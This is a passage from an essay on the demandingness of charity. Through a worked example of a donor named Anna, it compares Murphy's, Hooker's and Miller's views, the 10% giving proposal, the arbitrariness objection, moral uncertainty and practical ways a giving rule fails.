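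### Murphy's fair share and Hooker's rules

Liam Murphy has a much better reason for where he sets the limit. According to the summary of his *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he thinks complaints that morality demands too much do little more than defend the status quo. He objects instead to the unfairness of having to make up for others who don't do their part. He measures Anna's fair share by how well off she ends up. She must do as much good as she can, but never so much that she is worse off than she would be if everyone did their part from now on.

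This produces a definite limit that changes sensibly with the need. If a new disease doubled the need, everyone's share would go up. But Slater credits Cullity with showing that Murphy's limit also becomes oddly permissive when the number of possible helpers grows. Suppose ten children are drowning and only you and one other person could save them, so your share is five. Then a coach pulls up, eight passengers get out to take photographs, and none of them helps. Your share falls to one, although the children need you as much as before.

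Murphy's limit also doesn't protect you when there is nobody to share the burden with. If two strangers are drowning and only you can save them, but you would die doing it, your share is the whole rescue. Murphy accepts large demands in principle, so he may not mind, but Anna can't use his view to explain why the soldier needn't throw himself on the grenade.

Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism can explain that, because it takes into account the burden of getting nine people in ten to accept a rule. A rule that required people to die to save any two strangers would be extremely hard to teach, and most of those who learned it would break it when called on to die. A rule about giving must also be one that ordinary people could learn and keep.

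It is less clear that the best rule would be moderate. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that a demanding rule that people obey 30% of the time might do more good than an easier one that they obey 80% of the time. If the demanding rule requires $10,000 a year and the easier one $1,000, the first raises an average of $3,000 a person and the second $800. The answer may also change if we assume that 60% of people accept the rules instead of 90%, and it is hard to say why 90% is the right figure.

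Following such a rule also creates a problem when most people don't accept it. If Hooker's rule requires people to split the cost of ending extreme poverty, Anna will have to give little, and most of the cost will go unpaid. The rule he actually favours avoids this, but it lets Anna stop once her total sacrifice is significant, and the best-rules test was supposed to determine what counts as significant.

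### Miller's principle of sympathy

Richard Miller, who defends a strict duty of nearby rescue, has a separate principle for people in need generally. It requires you to care about them so much that caring more would put you at significant risk of making your life worse, once you have met your other responsibilities. It doesn't require more than that. The principle applies to your underlying attitude, not to each gift, so Anna doesn't have to ask every week whether giving another $100 would make her life worse.

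Miller thinks your life gets worse when you have to give up a worthwhile goal that you identify with, but not when you buy cheaper shoes. Anna could therefore keep her cello lessons. Her brother's rehabilitation would count among her other responsibilities, so she could pay for it before working out what she owes strangers. She would have to give up the new clothes and the phone, and also the meals out unless food is one of her passions.

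Miller's justification is that a choice is wrong only if nobody who respected all people equally could make it. Equal respect doesn't require equal concern. A mother who is more upset by her own child's illness than by a stranger's doesn't think the stranger matters less. And since she must respect herself too, she needn't do what he calls "violence to who one is".

Slater tests Miller's principle with people whose goals are expensive. Miller accepts that Louis, a character from Ronald Dworkin who lives for extremely refined food and drink, may keep much more of his money than other people. Slater adds a woman whose goal is to explore every capital city in the world. He then imagines that Leona Helmsley, the hotel owner who left millions to her dog, took real pride in being a villain. If so, becoming kinder would have damaged who she was, and Miller's principle couldn't require it. Rich people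 have had the best chance to develop expensive goals, so the principle demands least from those who could most easily help.

It can also demand too much from people with modest goals. Slater's Sally grew up poor and is surprised by each promotion. She has never expected to afford the things she once wanted, so giving away nearly all her spare money wouldn't threaten any of her goals. She would owe more than Louis because she had learned not to want much.

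Miller also doesn't say clearly what Anna's life must become worse than. If she compares it with a life in which she gives nothing, she may owe very little. Slater's example is Noah, who loves whisky and gives away a tenth of his modest income. If he stopped giving, he could buy another good bottle every month and educate his palate, which is a worthwhile goal. The principle may therefore release him from gifts he already makes quite happily.

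Miller could fix some of this by protecting only goals that someone on an ordinary income could pursue. Louis would then have to drink cheaper wine, and Sally could start to want more. Slater rejects the principle and suspects that no formula will work, but he agrees with Miller that looking at a person's general attitude is more promising than looking at each gift.

### A tenth of income

In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), Will MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord propose that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. By middle class they mean the top half of earners, apart from people with unusually high living costs, such as someone whose disability requires expensive care. They call this a very weak principle of sacrifice, and they chose a weak one so that it would survive the demandingness objection.

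Their reason is that the sacrifice is small and the benefit is huge. In *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, Aloyo (2023) reports the three philosophers' estimate that losing 10% of income lowers an average American's happiness by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale. If half of all Americans followed the principle, they would give an extra $612 billion a year, a little more than Americans now give to all causes. The philosophers admit that 10% is not a special number. They treat it as a minimum and leave open whether some people must give more.

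Aloyo supports the project but doubts that the principle is as weak as its name suggests. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $3,333 a month, slightly above the national median. The median rent for a one-bedroom flat there was about $2,700 in 2019, and childcare for a baby cost about $1,250 a month in the state. Together they exceed his take-home pay, and the principle might require him to give away another $333. He could share a flat or move out of the city, but few people would call that a very weak sacrifice.

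The estimate of lost happiness also has a weakness. It compares people with different incomes, but a donor gives up money they already had, and people usually mind losing something more than never having had it. Aloyo knows of no study that follows people who give away a tenth and accounts for how unusual they are.

A flat rate is also too easy on the rich. Someone who gives ten per cent of a $750,000 income keeps $675,000, and a retired couple with $5 million in property and a small income would owe almost nothing. Aloyo therefore prefers a rate that rises with income and takes account of wealth, like the scale Singer published. People can still quickly check whether they have met it, which is the main advantage of a fixed share.

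A fixed share also clarifies what Anna may do with the rest. Berg (2024) observes that effective altruists more or less treat giving 10% as the benchmark for being one, and that this doesn't rule out giving to less effective causes afterwards. If Anna had sent $7,500 to the malaria charity, she could support the shelter without having to show that it does as much good.

### What each position requires of Anna

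The table applies each position to Anna's usual year, in which she earns $75,000 before tax, takes home $60,000 and has $24,000 to spare. It uses the cautious estimate that averting a death costs $11,000. Several assumptions are invented, because the philosophers don't give figures.

| Position | What Anna must give each year | Deaths averted in ten years | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's latitude | No set sum, but something over time | Unknown | She makes other people's welfare one of her own ends |
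| Doing enough good | $16,000 | 14.5 | Enough is two thirds, and the most she could give is $24,000 |
| Murphy's fair share | $750 | 0.7 | Her share of the full cost is the 1% that Singer suggests in public |
| Hooker's best rules | $830 to $5,500 | 0.8 to 5 | Lower figure: the 90% who accept the rule split the same cost. Higher figure: a significant cost means giving up the clothes, meals and phone |
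| Miller's sympathy | $5,500 | 5 | None of the clothes, meals or phone serves a goal she identifies with |
| A tenth of income | $7,500 | 6.8 | She counts income before tax |

Every position leaves Anna at least $8,000, enough for her brother's rehabilitation, but the positions differ in how much she can then save for her pension. She can save $10,500 this year if she gives a tenth, but only $2,000 if she gives $16,000.

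Murphy's figure is the least certain because nobody has calculated exactly what everyone's share would be. If the full cost were ten times higher, Anna would owe $7,500, the same as under the fixed share. Murphy's $750 and Hooker's $830 are low because they assume that Anna needn't make up for people who give nothing. That assumption was hard to defend in the case of the person who refuses to pay $20 to save a life because someone else won't pay half. The highest figure, $16,000, depends on a fraction that nobody has justified. The better-supported positions imply that Anna should give about $5,500 to $7,500, though Miller's figure would fall if she had more expensive tastes.

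### Whether any line is arbitrary

If Anna must give $7,500, someone will ask why she needn't give $7,600. The extra $100 would hardly affect her, and it would buy nets to protect several dozen children. The same question arises at $7,600 and at every higher amount. Someone who prefers to keep their money can instead ask why they shouldn't give $100 less, repeat the question at each lower amount, and end up giving nothing. So no amount between the extremes seems defensible.

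The usual reply is that a boundary can be vague without being useless. When we need an exact boundary, we choose a point in the unclear region. A country that lets people vote at eighteen could reasonably have chosen seventeen or nineteen, but not four. In the same way, $7,500 may be an arbitrary choice within a range that isn't arbitrary. Giving nothing and living on $1,400 a year both lie outside that range.

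It also helps that falling short comes in degrees. If the right amount is $7,500 and Anna gives $7,400, she has done slightly less than she should. Nobody has to treat her like someone who gave nothing, so the exact amount matters little.

This reply answers people who say that a middle position is impossible because its edges are unclear, but it doesn't show that any particular range is right. The views behind Murphy's $750 and the $16,000 for doing enough good are each fairly definite and contradict each other, so the gap between them isn't a matter of vagueness. A follower of Singer will say that every figure in the table is too low, and that objection has to be answered with reasons.

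Aloyo raises a more practical worry about vague lines. A rule with no exceptions will be too harsh on people like the secretary, but a rule that makes exceptions for "unusually high" costs without defining them won't tell people what to do. Slater similarly thinks that people could easily rationalise their way out of giving a tenth. But a rule can guide Anna in most years without covering every year. *Is it Possible to be Too Yi 義?*, a post on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, quotes the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi, who thought that we should either hold to the standard or weigh the case, depending on which is right. It is hard to know which situation you are in. Anna might give a tenth without further thought in an ordinary year, and think again if she lost her job or her brother fell ill.

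### Giving when unsure which view is right

Anna may not know which of these views is correct, and some philosophers think her uncertainty is itself a reason to give. Almost every moral view permits her to send $5,500 to the malaria charity, while several imply that keeping it is wrong. Giving therefore looks safer, because she risks going without some clothes and meals out needlessly, whereas keeping the money risks doing something seriously wrong if Singer is correct.

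She also can't dismiss the strict views as one philosopher's odd opinion. In *Global Poverty and the Demands of Morality*, Toby Ord finds similarly strong demands in utilitarianism, in Singer's principle and in parts of Christian ethics, and argues that any plausible moral theory must share them.

The argument is stronger than it may appear. Let p be the chance, in Anna's opinion, that a strictly impartial view is correct, and let B and C be the benefit to others and the cost to her, as before. If the strict view is correct, keeping the money makes things worse by B − C. If a permissive view is correct, she may do either, and giving merely costs her C. Weighing the two possibilities by their chances, she should give when

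p × (B − C) > (1 − p) × C

which simplifies to B > C ÷ p. So her doubt works exactly like a multiplier of 1 ÷ p. For the $5,500, B is about 280 times C, so she should give it if she thinks there is even a one in 280 chance that the strict view is correct.

But if she puts the chance at one in ten, her multiplier is 10, and on the earlier figures she would have to keep giving until she was living on about $1,400 a year. She would then be organizing her life around a view she thinks is probably false. Many people take this as proof that the argument is flawed, and there are several suggestions about what the flaw is.

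We may be unable to compare the seriousness of wrongs across theories, because a utilitarian measures wrongness by lost welfare, while Kant asks whether you have abandoned an end you were bound to adopt. But it would be odd to conclude that Anna should ignore her doubts completely. If she thought there was an even chance that her neighbour's dog could feel pain, she wouldn't kick it, whether or not she could compare the theories.

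Another reply is that Anna should care about children, not about keeping her record clean. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has made this complaint against moral hedging in general. It is a fair criticism of someone who gives only to avoid the risk of having done wrong. But Anna can care about the children for their own sake and still be unsure how much she owes them.

The most damaging reply is that giving becomes a less safe option as the gifts get larger, because it is no longer true that almost every view permits them. If she has a duty to her brother, sending his $6,000 abroad would wrong him. On Vogt's reading of Kant, she also has a duty to develop her abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Douglas Portmore holds that a rational life keeps a reasonable balance between altruism and self-interest, so a life spent just above the level of a famine sufferer is irrational, however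 admirable. And if Temkin's fears about aid are justified, a gift might do harm.

Anna could instead divide her money among the views according to how likely she thinks each is to be right. If she gave the strict view a one in four chance, she would give away $6,000 of her $24,000 and use the rest as the permissive views allow. This resembles Zimo's midpoint, but it is not arbitrary, because the split changes when she hears a better argument, not when somebody takes a more extreme position. It also keeps an unlikely view from determining how she uses all her money. But it ignores how much is at stake, which was the point of the original argument.

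So uncertainty gives Anna a good reason to make the first gift, which costs her very little and is objectionable on hardly any view. It gives her a much weaker reason to give up her pension or neglect her brother.

### Asking other people for more or less

A person who holds a middle position also has to decide what to ask of others. Asking for 10% of income raises more than asking for 1% if more than a tenth as many people agree. Whether that many would agree is a psychological question, on which experiments offer suggestive but inconclusive evidence.

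In 1976, Robert Cialdini and David Schroeder reported on a door-to-door collection for the American Cancer Society. When the collectors added that even a penny would help, about 50% of people gave, compared with 29% of those who heard only the basic request, and the average gift was about the same in both groups. This fits Singer's decision to ask most people for a small percentage.

A large request can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one, especially if they refuse the large one. In a 1975 study, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to volunteer for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Asking people for a tenth of their income and then mentioning 1% might have the same effect, though people who noticed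 the technique might resent it.

Both studies involved a single request that took a few minutes or hours to satisfy. Neither measured how people would respond to a request to change how they lived for thirty years, and a person who has given a dollar at the door may feel that they have done enough. The evidence supports telling people that small gifts are worth making, but it doesn't show that asking Anna for 1% is better than asking her for 10%.

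### How a middle position goes wrong in practice

The most common way a middle position fails is that people move the line when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose Anna promises to give a quarter of whatever she has left after necessities. Her take-home pay rises by $10,000, she moves to a nicer flat, and what she counts as necessities rises from $36,000 to $46,000. She still has $24,000 left, so she still gives $6,000. After several more pay rises, she may be earning twice as much and giving the same amount. Aloyo raises a related problem with letting people judge the size of their own sacrifices, because a miser would be distraught at losing a little, and anyone could claim to feel the same.

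The sign of this failure is that every revision goes the same way. If Anna has changed her rule four times and given less each time, she should suspect her reasons, particularly if she found them shortly after seeing something she wanted to buy. It helps to decide how much of a pay rise she will give before she gets it, because she isn't yet relying on the money to pay for a flat.

Unlimited guilt is the opposite failure. Kant warned against the "fantastically virtuous" person who brings duty into every decision, which he said would turn virtue into a tyranny. Anna would have this problem if she gave her $7,500 and felt just as guilty as before, or if she couldn't buy a coffee without working out how many nets the money would buy. Some guilt makes sense if she has fallen short of what she thinks she owes. But if it stays the same whatever she does, it no longer reflects her conduct, and she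 might well escape it by refusing to think about poverty.

Exhaustion does harm more slowly. If Anna gave $18,000 a year for four years, then found it unbearable and never gave again, she would have given $72,000 and averted six or seven deaths. At $7,500 a year for thirty years, she would give $225,000 and avert about twenty. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to give an amount she can keep up. The warning signs are that she dreads her shifts, resents colleagues who take holidays, and starts hoping that the charity will turn out to be a fraud. People tire of things they could continue, so she shouldn't cut her gifts after one bad week. But if the feeling lasts for months, it is better for her to give less than to stop altogether.

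The people close to Anna may notice the last kind of failure before she does. She can meet every target for helping strangers and still be too busy to visit a friend in hospital, or donate the year's money in January and have nothing left when her brother needs help in March. A single lapse proves little. It is more serious if her brother has stopped telling her when he is in trouble because he expects her to compare him with a child in Burkina Faso.
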